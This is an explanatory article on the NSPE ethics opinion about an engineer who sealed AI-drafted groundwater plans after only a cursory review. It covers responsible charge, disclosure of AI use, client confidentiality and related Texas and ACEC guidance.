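### A licensed engineer's duty when sealing AI-assisted work

In the United States, a licensed engineer applies a seal to plans and takes professional responsibility for them. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered how this applies to AI in an ethics opinion, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*.

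The opinion concerns an environmental engineer, Engineer A, whose mentor had retired and could no longer review drafts. Engineer A used AI software to draft a report on a contaminant, then checked its facts against professional journals. Engineer A also used a new AI drafting tool to prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure, but gave these only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features required by local regulations.

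NSPE concluded that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing them without having kept "responsible charge" of the work. NSPE defines responsible charge as being "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion." Reviewing documents only after someone else has prepared them does not meet this definition. AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as work by a person.

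A licensed engineer who sees an AI agent's calculations only once they are finished does not have responsible charge, even after a thorough review. The opinion compares AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the results and understand them before accepting them. Many software teams require less of the person who approves an agent's pull request, who may be the first human to read the code.

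The duty makes practical sense because an engineer who helped choose the loads and assumptions is more likely to notice when a result doesn't fit them. But that involvement also makes the engineer a poor independent checker, because they may share the design's mistaken assumptions. A project that needs an independent check therefore needs a second engineer who did not help direct the AI.

The opinion is less clear about disclosure. Its discussion argues that Engineer A should have acknowledged the AI under the rule on crediting contributors, because it had shaped the report and plans so much. But its conclusion says engineers have no professional or ethical obligation to tell a client about AI use unless their contract requires it. It recommends that they consider doing so when AI plays a significant part.

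NSPE also criticised Engineer A for entering the client's private information into open-source AI software without permission, which it considered equivalent to making the information public. That is too broad as a general rule, because an engineer can run some open-source models on a private computer without sending the data to anyone. Engineers still have a duty to get the client's permission before the data leaves their control.

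Other American guidance leaves engineers similar freedom to use AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, which licenses the state's engineers, advises that AI software is a tool and that neither state law nor the board's rules directly ban it. The voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024) from ACEC, a trade association of American engineering firms, offer information that firms may consider in their policies, confidentiality requirements and contracts.

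The NSPE case is an example of how a cursory review can fail, but it can't show how often AI drafting tools make such errors. Engineer A had lost a human reviewer and used AI to help with the drafting, so the client was the next person to examine the work. Under the opinion, an engineer who keeps responsible charge can meet the standard without having a second engineer check AI-assisted plans, unless a contract or a public authority requires an independent check.
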